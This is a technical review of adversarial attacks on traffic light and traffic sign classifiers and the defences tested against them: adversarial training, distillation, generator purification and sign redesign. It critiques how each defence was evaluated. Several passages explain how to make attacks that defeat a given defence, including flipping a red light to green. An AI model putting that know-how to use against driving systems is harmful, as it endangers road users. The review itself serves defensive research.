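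In the linear red-green classifier from the first section, the inner problem needs no search because the worst change always moves the score by 0.96 towards the wrong colour. For a red light with a score of −3, this change raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.12. At a score of −0.5, it raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.95. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by pushing the scores of red lights further below zero and by shrinking weights that contribute little to the right answer, since every weight adds to the 0.96 shift.

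A deep network has no such formula for the worst change, so the program searches for that change, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent.

### What it costs

The search also accounts for most of the computation in training. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) explain in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* that an ordinary training step runs the network forward once and backward once, and an attack of K steps adds K more of these double passes. With K = 5, training should therefore take about six times as much computation. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training took them about 11 hours on one graphics processor, and their version of adversarial training took about two days. Once trained, the network runs as fast in the car as an ordinary one. For a set of 477 images, even a hundredfold increase in training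 time would hardly matter.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images for as long as the network is in use. Suppose the value of one pixel near the lamp averages 0.50 in images of green lights and 0.48 in images of red ones. That is a weak cue, but hundreds like it can together give a reliable answer, and ordinary training uses them all. An attacker who can change each pixel value by 0.031 can reverse every one of these cues. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore them, even though they would have helped it classify unaltered images.

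*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy on clean images for the adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench ranking. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, 41 of them could be compared with the published accuracy of an ordinary network of identical design, and they were on average 7.9 points less accurate. For all the ranked networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points, although some of those comparisons used an ordinary network of only a related design.

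Traffic light classifiers may lose less accuracy from adversarial training. A lit red lamp and a lit green one differ by far more than 0.031 in their red and green values, unless the camera has overexposed them to white, so a colour classifier should need the weak cues less. No figure from the 2020 study is available to test this guess.

Some newer methods let the designer set the balance between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, a common one, trains the network to minimise the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times the largest difference the attack can cause between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for one network on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, with little change in robust accuracy, which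 stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

### How distillation hides the gradient

Defensive distillation keeps the ordinary images and changes the labels. As *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* recounts, Papernot and colleagues adapted it from a technique for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. It relies on a setting called the temperature, T, in the formula that turns a network's scores z into probabilities:

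pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the usual formula. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together for the same scores.

The designer first trains a network at a high temperature, say 100. To output confident probabilities at that temperature, the network has to produce very large scores. Suppose it gives an image of a red light the scores in this table:

| Class | Score | Probability at T = 100 | Probability at T = 1 |
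|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 600 | 94.6% | 100%, to within rounding |
| Yellow | 300 | 4.7% | about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| Green | 100 | 0.6% | about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |

The probabilities at T = 100 become the labels for a second network of the same design. These probabilities carry more information than the label "red" alone because they also show that this light looked more like yellow than green. The second network is also trained at T = 100, so it learns equally large scores. The designer then sets the temperature to 1 and deploys the second network.

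At that point the gradient of the usual loss disappears. The gradient for each score is proportional to the difference between the probability and the label, which here is about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores a number that small as zero, so an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in. This is gradient masking, because a change to the input that shifts the scores enough still changes the classifier's answer.

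Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the scores had grown. Their average size was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. To get round the problem they dropped the probabilities and worked on the scores directly. Their attack looks for a small change that also makes the following quantity small, where t is the class the attacker wants:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

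The inner maximum is the highest score among the other classes, and κ sets the margin by which the attacker wants class t to exceed it. For an attack that aims at green, f starts at 600 − 100 = 500, whereas for an ordinary network it might start at 5. But the distilled network's scores also respond about 100 times as strongly to each change in the image. If one unit of change lowers f by 2 in the ordinary network, it lowers f by 200 in the distilled one, so the attacker needs 2.5 units to bring f to zero in either network. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the usual loss would also have restored the gradient.

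Defensive distillation had appeared to cut the success rate of earlier attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner developed attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. They also found that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled a distilled one, so an attacker didn't need the distilled network's gradient.

This explains both of distillation's failures on traffic lights. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the scores, and the spatial attack, in its common form, tries rotations and shifts until one works, without needing a gradient. Hiding the gradient therefore interferes with neither. Wan and colleagues' result is unsurprising, but it is still a useful check that a three-colour classifier behaves like other networks here.

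### Why adversarial training seemed to help against only one attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so its success rate can stay at 100% even when a defence forces it to make larger changes. If every weight in the earlier linear classifier is exactly 0.01 in size, reversing the classification of a red light scored −0.5 takes a change of about 4 steps out of 255 to each colour value, and reversing one scored −3 takes about 25 steps. A defence that moved all red lights from −0.5 to −3 would make the required change six times as large, but the attack would still succeed on every image.

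The informative measurement is how much the attack had to change an image, or the share of images on which it succeeded with changes below a stated size. Neither summary of the 2020 study mentions such a limit. Without one, the fact that the figures in the Carlini-Wagner column did not fall is weak evidence against adversarial training.

A spatial attack normally has limits, such as a maximum angle and a maximum shift. A network can still classify some images correctly under every rotation and shift within those limits, so a better network can lower the attack's success rate. The pattern in the results could appear even if adversarial training had helped equally against both attacks.

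Another explanation is that the training used spatially attacked images, though neither summary names the attack used. Training on rotated and shifted lights would be close to the ordinary practice of varying the training images. It would have some value on the road, where a detector's box is often slightly off and the lit lamp moves within the crop, but it would give no reason to expect resistance to faint changes in colour values. If the network instead trained on Carlini-Wagner images, the improvement against spatial attacks would be more interesting, because the defence would have carried over to an attack not used in training.

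Metzen and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet illustrate how narrow the benefit of adversarial training can be. They tested defences against universal patches, each a single pattern that has to work on many images. An undefended network had 55% accuracy on clean images and 2% under the strongest patch. Adversarial training with patches made separately for each image raised accuracy under the strongest patch to only 6%. Another method, which updated a single universal patch during training, kept 41% accuracy against patches whose search began from random noise, but only 9% when the search began from a piece of a real photograph. Both patches were the same size and came from the same family of attack, so the drop was due to the starting point alone.

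If Wan and colleagues tested the retrained network on images made against the undefended one, they measured transfer, which is usually a weaker threat than new attacks computed against the retrained network. Khan and colleagues report no fall in the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate, which hints that Wan and colleagues did compute new images, at least for that attack. At its basic setting, the attack stops just past the point where the network's answer changes, so its images often fail on another network, and reusing them would probably have lowered the success rate.

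No similar hint exists for the spatial attack, where the answer matters most, although a strong test would need little compute. Combining 31 rotation angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts gives 775 versions of an image, which a classifier can process in seconds. If none of them changes the classifier's prediction, the image is safe against every combination of rotation and shift on that grid.

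### What 477 rendered images can establish

Neither summary includes the number of images Wan and colleagues kept for testing. If they had held back a fifth of the 477 images, they would have tested on about 95, or 32 of each colour. If an attack succeeded on half of them and the defended and undefended tests were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. For red lights alone, the equivalent gap would be about 25 points. With four combinations of defence and attack, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one would show an improvement of that size by luck. Comparing the two networks image by image would be more sensitive.

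The images probably also resemble one another more than real photographs do. A simulator draws its traffic lights from a limited set of models, and frames recorded a moment apart may be near copies. Glare, flicker, dirt and overexposure add variation to real photographs. A network can score very well on the rendered images by learning features that real photographs lack, and the attack then manipulates those features. Pavlitska and colleagues object that the threat is unrealistic, because the study used no detector or real data and an attacker would need a new pattern for each image.

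The size of the training set may have mattered more than the size of the test set. Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training because the network has to classify correctly both an image and every permitted variation of it. Wu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With those images alone, one of their networks reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step gradient attack. The same design reached 94.4% and 73.8% when 90% of its training images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones. The 2020 study had about 160 images per colour. An engineer could easily repeat it at a sensible scale by rendering hundreds of thousands of traffic lights in CARLA.

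### Where adversarial training stands in 2026

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, adversarial training has improved considerably on the 46% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. Bunzel lists the top RobustBench entry at 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. That entry combines adversarial training with a step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Wu and colleagues used adversarial training without this step and reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest entry in the ranking dated from 2024.

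An attacker can still fool even the record-holding network on about one image in four. The network also makes more mistakes than ordinary networks when nobody is attacking it. Its error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images is 6.4%, about thirteen times the 0.5% of the best ordinary networks.

These results also require more computing power than most traffic light projects would use. Wu and colleagues trained their best network for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, at about three batches of 1,024 images per second. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the run took about 43 hours. Small networks do much worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists an established method, AWP, at 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy with an 18-layer network. Classifiers that identify a traffic light's colour are often smaller still, because they have to run on every frame.

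CIFAR-10 results don't predict how well a traffic light classifier would do, because CIFAR-10 includes classes such as cats and dogs that are hard to tell apart in a tiny photograph, while the three lamp colours are meant to be easy to tell apart. The number of classes also seems to matter, since the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only 44.78%. A well-trained colour classifier might do better than 75% at the same budget, but this would need to be measured.

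### Adversarial training on real traffic light images

Metzen and colleagues applied the method to real images in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, using a YOLOv3 detector. Their attack places one digital patch of 64 by 64 pixels at varying positions in images of 1,280 by 704 pixels. The patch covers 0.45% of the image but is nearly six times as wide as the average light in that dataset.

A universal patch changes the min-max problem. The attacker no longer picks the worst change for each image and has to find a single patch ξ that does the most damage on average:

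min_θ max_ξ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, F(x, ξ), y) ]

F is the operation that pastes the patch into the image. Solving the inner problem properly would require optimising a patch over the whole dataset after every network update, which is far too slow. Metzen and colleagues instead keep a small library of patches, ten for the traffic lights, and improve it during training. For each training image, the program picks a patch from the library, strengthens it with a few gradient steps, and trains the detector on the image with the stronger patch. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the stronger version. Metzen and colleagues give each patch its own target class so that the library does not fill up with versions of the same attack.

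They evaluated the detectors by mean recall, the share of real lights found, and by mean average precision, which also falls when the detector reports lights that do not exist. Both are averaged over the classes and range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Single evolving patch | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
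| Library, random starts | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Library, starts from real images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The best version kept nearly all of its precision under attack and lost none on clean images. This result is much stronger evidence for adversarial training than the 2020 study, because the images are real, the test includes detection, and Metzen and colleagues optimised new patches against the defended networks without using the patches from training. The quality of the training attack again made a large difference. Precision under attack was only 0.17 when training used a library of one patch and a single gradient step.

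Clean accuracy did not fall here, unlike in Bunzel's results, probably because a patch leaves most of the image untouched and the detector can learn to ignore the patch without giving up cues elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, training with the library even raised clean accuracy from 55% to 59%.

The detector was weak and missed more than half the lights even without an attack. Most of the damage to the undefended version came from phantom lights reported on or near the patch, and a car that checks detections against a map could discard some of those. The averages don't separate red-to-green errors from other mistakes. The training covered only patches, so a detector that ignores a patch may still fail against faint changes spread over the whole image or coloured light aimed at the lens.

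*VATLD* (2020), which studies real traffic light detectors, questions how much engineers can learn from pixel-level attacks, because it is often unclear what the adversarial examples have in common or how to act on them. It presents a visual tool meant to find vulnerable cases that an engineer can interpret, and to improve the detector on those cases.

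## Defences tried on traffic sign classifiers

Researchers have tested more defences on traffic signs than on traffic lights, partly because test material is easier to obtain or make. GTSRB, the standard German collection, holds over 50,000 cropped images of 43 kinds of sign, and anyone with a printer can make a false sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 papers on attacks, published from 2017 onwards. Most of the attacks target classifiers.

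The quality of the tests varies widely. Adversarial training and redesigned signs were tested against attacks computed on the finished, defended network. The defences with the highest reported accuracy, which clean the image or check it against something else, were mostly tested against attacks designed without taking the defence into account.

### Adversarial training against logos and blank signs

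An adversarial example usually starts from an image of the kind the network learned from. But a sign classifier also gives an answer for a company logo or a painted disc, if the detector passes one on, and its training has taught it nothing about such things. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, tested whether attackers could exploit this. Their classifier was a small convolutional network with 98.5% accuracy on GTSRB. For each starting image x and target sign, the attack looked for a change δ that made this quantity small:

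c · (1/B) Σᵢ F( τᵢ(x + M·δ) ) + max( ‖δ‖, L )

F is the Carlini-Wagner quantity from the previous section, which falls as the target sign's score rises relative to the others. The transformations τᵢ vary brightness, perspective and size at random, and the attack averages over B of them so that the result still works as a real car approaches the sign. The mask M confines the change to the sign. The floor L removes any advantage from making the pattern very faint, since printing and filming would wipe out such a pattern. For blank signs, the attack limited only where the change could appear, using a shape such as a heart or a line of text.

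Sitawarin and colleagues then retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean images and adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, and repeated the attack on the retrained network. The success rate is the share of all attempts in which the network output the target sign chosen for that attempt.

| Starting image | Attempts | Success, undefended | Success, adversarially trained |
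|---|---|---|---|
| Real signs | 440 | 54.3% | 2.5% |
| Logos | 140 | 85.7% | 11.4% |
| Blank signs | 180 | 29.4% | 6.7% |

Adversarial training reduced the number of successful attacks by about 95% for those starting from real signs, 87% for logos and 77% for blank signs, so it helped less with images unlike its training data. The 140 logo attempts used only seven logos, with 20 targets each, so they are far from independent.

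The attack was adaptive to this defence. Adversarial training adds no step when the car uses the network, so an attacker who computes gradients on the retrained network has already taken the defence into account. The low success rates still need some caution, because training on one-step attacks can produce masked gradients. The black-box tests in *DARTS* cannot rule this out, since they used a second, undefended network. The attack also balanced success against visibility. The average size of its changes to real signs (the sum of the absolute changes) hardly rose after the retraining, from 37.7 to 38.9, and a more visible pattern would probably have succeeded more often. The 2.5% counts only answers that matched the attacker's target, so it is not the network's error rate.

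Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs that no retraining could defend against. A sheet of ridged lenses covers two interleaved pictures, so the driver sees one sign and the camera sees another if their viewing angles differ by about 12.5 to 25 degrees. The camera records an ordinary picture of the wrong sign, which the classifier identifies correctly.

### Random crops, a second network and a text reader

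Khan and colleagues, whose 2022 paper summarised the first traffic light experiment, proposed combining several defences for US signs. They trained two large networks, Inception-V3 and ResNet-152, on 18 kinds of sign from the LISA collection of dashboard videos recorded around San Diego.

The system first runs a new image through both Inception-V3 and a text reader. If the text reader finds words that match a known sign, such as "STOP", the system uses that answer, even when Inception-V3 gives a different one. If there is no match, the system cuts eight random crops for Inception-V3 and ten for ResNet-152, enlarges each to full size, and takes the most common of the 18 answers.

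The hybrid was tested on 1,451 images, alongside simpler forms of input preprocessing. The momentum method in the table is an iterated gradient attack that keeps some of its previous direction at each step. All the attacks except Carlini-Wagner could change each colour value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Momentum | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner |
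|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception-V3) | 98% | 75% | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| JPEG compression | 88% | 76% | 23% | 24% | 87% |
| 4-bit colour | 98% | 75% | 12% | 11% | 60% |
| Black and white | 98% | 66% | 56% | 57% | 67% |
| Random crops alone | 99% | 84% | 53% | 58% | 89% |
| Full hybrid | 99% | 89% | 87% | 87% | 89% |

The paper's headline improvements of 50% and 55% are relative. The hybrid beat the next best defence by at most 31 percentage points, and it did no better than random crops alone against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

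Khan and colleagues call these attacks white-box and define the term to include knowledge of the defence, but they computed every attack on plain Inception-V3, without the crops, the second network or the text reader. The attacks were therefore fixed attacks, and the voting rule explains much of the result. ResNet-152 has ten of the 18 votes, so if it gives the same answer for all ten of its crops, that answer wins, whatever the attack has done to Inception-V3. The experiment thus largely measured whether changes computed for one network would transfer to another.

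The results for individual signs fit this explanation. A text reader can't help with signs that mostly carry no words, such as curves, merges, lane ends, pedestrian crossings, roundabouts and signals ahead. The hybrid still recognised about 83% of them under projected gradient descent, weighted by the number of images, so that accuracy must have come from the crops and the unattacked second network.

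Khan and colleagues also doubled the budget to 0.2 and found that the hybrid's accuracy hardly changed, which they took as evidence of resilience. By the checks described earlier, the steady accuracy is instead a sign that the attack was probably aimed at the wrong target.

An adaptive attacker would average both networks' gradients over random crops, an approach that reduced the accuracy of an earlier defence based on random resizing to zero. Attacking the text reader may be easier, because a matched word overrides the classifier. An attacker who gets the reader to find "STOP" on another sign doesn't need to fool either network. Nobody attacked the reader in this experiment, so its robustness to attack is unknown.

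### Rebuilding the image with a generator

Purification replaces the incoming image with a cleaned version before classification. JPEG compression is a crude form of it. *AR-GAN* (Salek, Mamun and Chowdhury, 2024) uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. As both improve, the generator learns to produce images like those in the training set, which in this case contains clean photographs of signs.

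To purify an image x, the system searches for the numbers that make the generator draw the closest match:

z* = argmin_z ‖ G(z) − x ‖²

It then discards the input image x and classifies the rebuilt image G(z*). The generator has only learned to draw clean signs, so the hope is that it can reproduce the sign but not the perturbation. The search for z* takes 2,250 steps of gradient descent from each of 20 random starting points. A second training round teaches the classifier to recognise the rebuilt images, which are slightly inaccurate.

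Salek and colleagues tested the method on LISA images with just two classes, stop signs and speed limit signs of any value. They used 1,562 images of 32 by 32 pixels and kept a fifth for testing.

| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | 99.7% | 68.7% | 32.3% | 26.2% | 44.1% |
| JPEG compression | 99.7% | 75.4% | 61.3% | 61.7% | 58.5% |
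| Added random noise | 94.9% | 80.5% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 75.4% |
| Generator | 94.9% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 91.7% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer. The generator kept nearly all its clean accuracy under attack, but it misread about 5% of unaltered images, compared with 0.3% for JPEG compression. It also took 0.6 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres.

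The test was easy because a stop sign and a speed limit sign differ in colour, shape and lettering, so a rough reconstruction is enough to tell them apart. The easier task helped the simpler defences. Under projected gradient descent, reducing images to 4-bit colour kept accuracy at 44% here, compared with only 11% in the 18-class experiment, though the attack settings also differed. The size of the attack is hard to establish. Salek and colleagues describe a Euclidean limit of 0.1, which would be a tiny change, but they print the update rule for a limit on each colour value.

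More importantly, "white-box" here means that the attacker knows the classifier. Salek and colleagues describe no attack that works through the generator. They took the search for z* from Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues had already partly broken. An attacker could try the identity approximation that worked against other preprocessing. Another option is to search among the generator's own drawings for one that stays near x and fools the classifier:

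min_z ‖ G(z) − x ‖² + c · f( G(z) )

Here f is again the Carlini-Wagner quantity. If such an image exists, purification should return it almost unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. Until someone runs attacks of this kind on AR-GAN, its 92% is an upper limit, and we don't know how far below it the true figure lies.

Other purifiers have had mixed results. Sitawarin and colleagues note that white-box attackers had already defeated MagNet, which passes images through networks trained to reproduce clean ones. The most realistic reconstruction method in *Keep It Real*, however, kept most of its accuracy against attacks that used approximate gradients.

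Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Each run gives a slightly different result, and the chain of steps is long. Randomness and long chains are two of the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. A fair attack on a diffusion purifier therefore has to average over many runs and compute gradients through the whole chain or a good approximation of it.

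### A detector made for one infrared attack

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* at a security conference in February 2026. Their attack uses an infrared flashlight to project a pattern of small blocks onto a sign. People cannot see the pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. The researchers also tried several defences.

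On GTSRB images with a simulated pattern in dim light, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time against an undefended classifier. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours reduced this to 61.8%, and adversarial training reduced it to 62.9%. An attacker who allowed for the smoothing would succeed at least as often. The difference from the 2.5% in *DARTS* probably has two causes. The tests appear to have been untargeted, so that any wrong sign counted as a success, because the undefended figure matches the one from Zimmer and colleagues' untargeted tests. Blocks of projected light also differ from the kind of change used in most adversarial training.

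Their own defence uses a general-purpose segmentation network to divide the picture into regions, and rejects a sign if the number of regions exceeds a threshold, since the projected blocks add many edges. In photographs from a fixed camera, only about 2% of attacked images got past it, and it raised no false alarms on 54 clean images. In video from a moving car, 25.3% got past, probably because distant signs were too small to segment well.

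Zimmer and colleagues compare the 25.3% with the figures for smoothing and adversarial training, but those figures came from digitally altered images, not photographs. They also chose the thresholds (22 regions for the fixed camera and 9 for the moving one) on the same photographs they used to score the detector. They report no attack adapted to the detector, though their other results suggest how one might work. In the untargeted digital tests, 32 blocks gave a success rate of about 90%, compared with 95% for 192 blocks. An attacker could use fewer blocks, or join them into larger patches, so that the detector counts fewer regions.

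### Redesigning the signs

All these defences take the appearance of the signs as given. Public authorities decide what signs look like, however, and could choose designs that are harder to confuse. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, added the design standard S to the min-max problem of adversarial training:

min_{S, θ} E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with x drawn from images of signs built to S

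The defender now adjusts the symbols on the signs along with the network's parameters θ.

This can help because an attacker limited to small changes has more differences between signs to overcome. Suppose two warning signs have black symbols on white, each covering 200 pixels, and 160 of those pixels coincide. The signs then differ at only 80 pixels, or 240 colour values. If one symbol becomes pure blue, the 160 shared pixels also differ by one colour value each, and the total rises to 360.

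Shua and colleagues worked with seven signs, including "no overtaking", "slippery road" and "children". They pasted the symbols into photographs of real signs and varied the lighting, blur and noise to make 22,050 images. For each sign, they trained networks on five alternative symbols and kept the symbol that gave the highest robust accuracy. They then adjusted the colours by gradient descent. In each round, they attacked the network and changed one symbol's colour slightly to reduce the loss.

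The table compares adversarial training on the old and new designs. The pixel attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and the sticker attack places four coloured squares covering about 5% of the image.

| Network and attack | Clean, old signs | Clean, new signs | Robust, old signs | Robust, new signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pixel changes | 87.8% | 93.5% | 49.3% | 74.4% |
| MobileNet, pixel changes | 77.3% | 89.3% | 28.1% | 60.6% |
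| VGG, pixel changes | 88.0% | 93.3% | 48.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, stickers | 95.8% | 97.1% | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet, stickers | 92.5% | 95.6% | 45.3% | 69.9% |

This is the best-tested improvement among the sign defences. The attacks had full access to the final networks, and a new sign design adds no hidden processing step for an attacker to get round. Shua and colleagues compared four sticker attacks and reported results for the strongest. They also reported only the best of ten runs of the colour search, chosen on separate validation images. This may slightly inflate the figures, but the improvement appears in every network. They also tried a program that can prove a network's answer safe. In ten minutes per image, it found no adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed, but it proved no image safe.

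Most of the improvement came from colour. The search pushed the symbols towards extreme colours, such as pure red or pure blue. Assigning extreme colours at random worked less well than changing only the symbols, so it matters which colour each sign gets.

People could still read the new signs. In an online study with 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% for the existing designs, 93% for those optimised against stickers and 90% for those optimised against pixel changes. The study did not cover colour-blind drivers. Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for the road, since it covers seven of at least 43 signs and each design resists only one kind of attack. The redesigned signs also exist only as synthetic images. When an ordinary network trained on synthetic images of the existing signs was tested on real photographs, its accuracy fell from 93% to 79%.

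### What carries over to traffic lights

None of these experiments included a traffic light, so their relevance to lights has to be inferred. The defence that most clearly does not transfer to lights relies on past images. In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) looked up three older Street View photographs of the sign ahead, classified them along with the current image, and took a majority vote. The attack used a search program to choose the shape and position of a shadow that would mislead the classifier. It fooled the undefended classifier on all five test signs. The vote corrected all five errors, while adversarial training on shadows corrected two.

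With five signs, the Wilson interval for the vote's success rate runs from 57% to 100%. Three matching old photographs outvote the current one, whatever it contains, so the experiment in effect tested whether the classifier could read 15 unaltered photographs. The shadow was not designed to defeat the vote, and Etim and Szefer assume that an attacker can alter neither the archive nor the car's position signal. Under those assumptions, the defence acts as a map of signs, which can go out of date. Etim and Szefer acknowledge that it fails for new signs and may raise a false warning when a sign has changed.

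An old photograph doesn't show the current state of a traffic light. Voting with old photographs could even cause a red light to be read as green. If lights are green 45% of the time, three independent photographs will all show green at about 9% of junctions, where they would outvote a correct reading of red every time. Old photographs could help confirm where a light hangs and how its lamps are arranged, but a detailed map can already store that.

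Traffic lights carry no words, so the text reader in the hybrid defence has no direct equivalent. The closest substitute is the position of the lit lamp. In a vertical signal with red at the top, a "green" reading conflicts with the top lamp being lit. This check would be useful only if an attack on the colour did not also shift the lamp's apparent position. It would also need a safer rule for resolving conflicts. Khan and colleagues' system uses the text result, but a car should treat the light as red or unknown.

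Purification seems riskier for lights than for signs. The average light in the Bosch dataset is 11 pixels wide, and strong exposure can bleach its lamp almost to white. Given such an image, a generator trained on clean images would still produce a clean lamp of some colour. The classifier might then assign high confidence to a colour the generator supplied, whereas the original image would have fallen below the confidence threshold and been classified as "unknown".

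The results from *DARTS* probably carry over to traffic lights. A traffic light classifier will also assign a colour to a brake lamp, a shop sign or a reflection, and adversarial training on real lights may protect it less well against patterns that start from such objects. A system like Apollo, which searches only near the mapped position of a light, gives the attacker fewer places to put such a pattern than a detector that searches the whole image.

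Traffic lights could in principle be redesigned too, because authorities standardise them as well as signs. But the change that helped signs most was giving each one a distinct colour, and traffic lights already rely on colour. Red and green differ strongly in two of the three colour channels, so there is probably less left to gain. Lamps could also have different shapes, such as a square for red and a circle for green. In an 11 by 23 pixel image of a three-lamp signal, each lamp is at most about 7 pixels across, and a square and a circle of that size differ in only about 10 pixels. The shapes would therefore help mainly at close range, when the car may already need to be braking.

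## Testing and certifying a classifier trained on the Nexar traffic light images

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, attacked an undefended classifier trained on real photographs of traffic lights. They needed to alter fewer than two pixels on average to change its output. Their search can show that a classifier is fragile but in practice can't prove that one is safe. Randomised smoothing is a defence that provably protects against changes below a calculated size, but that size is typically too small to cover the one-pixel changes they found.

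### The images and the network

Nexar, a dashboard camera company, released the photographs for a competition that opened in November 2016. Entrants got 18,659 labelled images for training, and Nexar scored their entries on another 500,000. The labels are red, green and no traffic light, with no class for yellow, and they refer only to lights in the car's direction of travel.

Nexar scored each competition entry by multiplying its accuracy by exp(−m/100), where m is the network's size in megabytes, which favoured small networks. Wicker and colleagues call the network they tested the winner, but Nexar lists it third. Alon Burg, who designed the network, used three convolutional layers and kept it to 1.2 megabytes. Its accuracy peaked at about 90% on the training images and 87% on test images. The first-place entry averaged several networks and may have been harder to fool.

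Burg's network takes the whole scene as input, shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels (37,632 colour values), and has no detector to find the traffic light first. A light 20 pixels wide in a frame 1,280 pixels wide would be less than 2 pixels wide after shrinking, so a single pixel can cover a large part of it.

### The search as a game

The search needs only the network's outputs. It begins with SIFT, an image-processing method that finds keypoints, which are spots lighter or darker than their surroundings, at several scales. SIFT gives each keypoint a position, a size and a strength. The search then places a bell-shaped probability distribution over each keypoint, with more weight on the stronger ones, so that it mostly tries pixels that stand out.

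Wicker and colleagues describe the rest as a two-player game. One player picks a keypoint, and the other picks a nearby pixel and turns it white or black. They take turns until the network changes its answer or the total change exceeds a limit. In these experiments the players cooperate, and their reward is 1 divided by the number of colour values changed. The reward for succeeding with one pixel is normally 1/3, because a pixel has three colour values, and the reward for succeeding with two is 1/6.

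There are far too many possible games to play them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play Go. It plays random games to the end and records the rewards. It then favours opening moves with a high value of

r̄ⱼ + √( 2 ln n / nⱼ )

where r̄ⱼ is the average reward after move j, nⱼ is the number of times the program has tried that move, and n is the number of tries for all moves together. Suppose it has tried one keypoint 16 times with an average reward of 0.30, and another 4 times with an average of 0.15. The values are 0.91 and 1.37, so it tries the second keypoint again despite the poorer results, because it knows less about it.

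### What the search found

On 1,000 Nexar images, the search changed the network's classification by altering an average of 4.85 colour values, or about 1.6 pixels, in 0.3 seconds per image. The same method, with a time limit of one minute per image, needed to alter an average of 9 values on a CIFAR-10 network, even though those images have only a twelfth as many values.

In two of the published examples, changing one pixel made the network classify a green light as red, with 56% and 76% confidence. In others, it made the network classify a red light as green, which is more dangerous. The confidence was 90% in one image and 95% in another, so a confidence threshold would have to be very strict to reject them.

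Wicker and colleagues then ran a targeted search for changes that would make the network classify an image as green. They left out the images it already classified as green, and the search succeeded on all 500 that remained, changing an average of 3.23 values per image. These 500 include scenes with no light and probably some green lights that the network had misclassified, for which the "attack" corrected an error. The average for red lights alone is therefore unknown, but the search changed every red classification to green.

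The two averages also suggest that green was the easier answer to produce. If the untargeted search did at least as well as the targeted one on those 500 images, the 500 images classified as green must have needed at least 6.5 changed values on average.

These attacks are digital, and nobody at the roadside can turn a single pixel white in the image from a moving car's camera. In a limited physical test, Wicker and colleagues altered photographs of traffic lights in Oxford until YOLO labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. One altered picture still fooled YOLO after they printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances. This shows that such changes can still work after being photographed, but a flat print is much easier to control than a real junction.

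### Finding an error and proving that none exists

For any image, there is a smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. If a search finds a change that causes an error, the smallest one can be no larger. For example, if turning one pixel white is enough, the smallest change has a Euclidean size of at most √3, or about 1.73. A failed search doesn't set a lower limit, because a better search might succeed.

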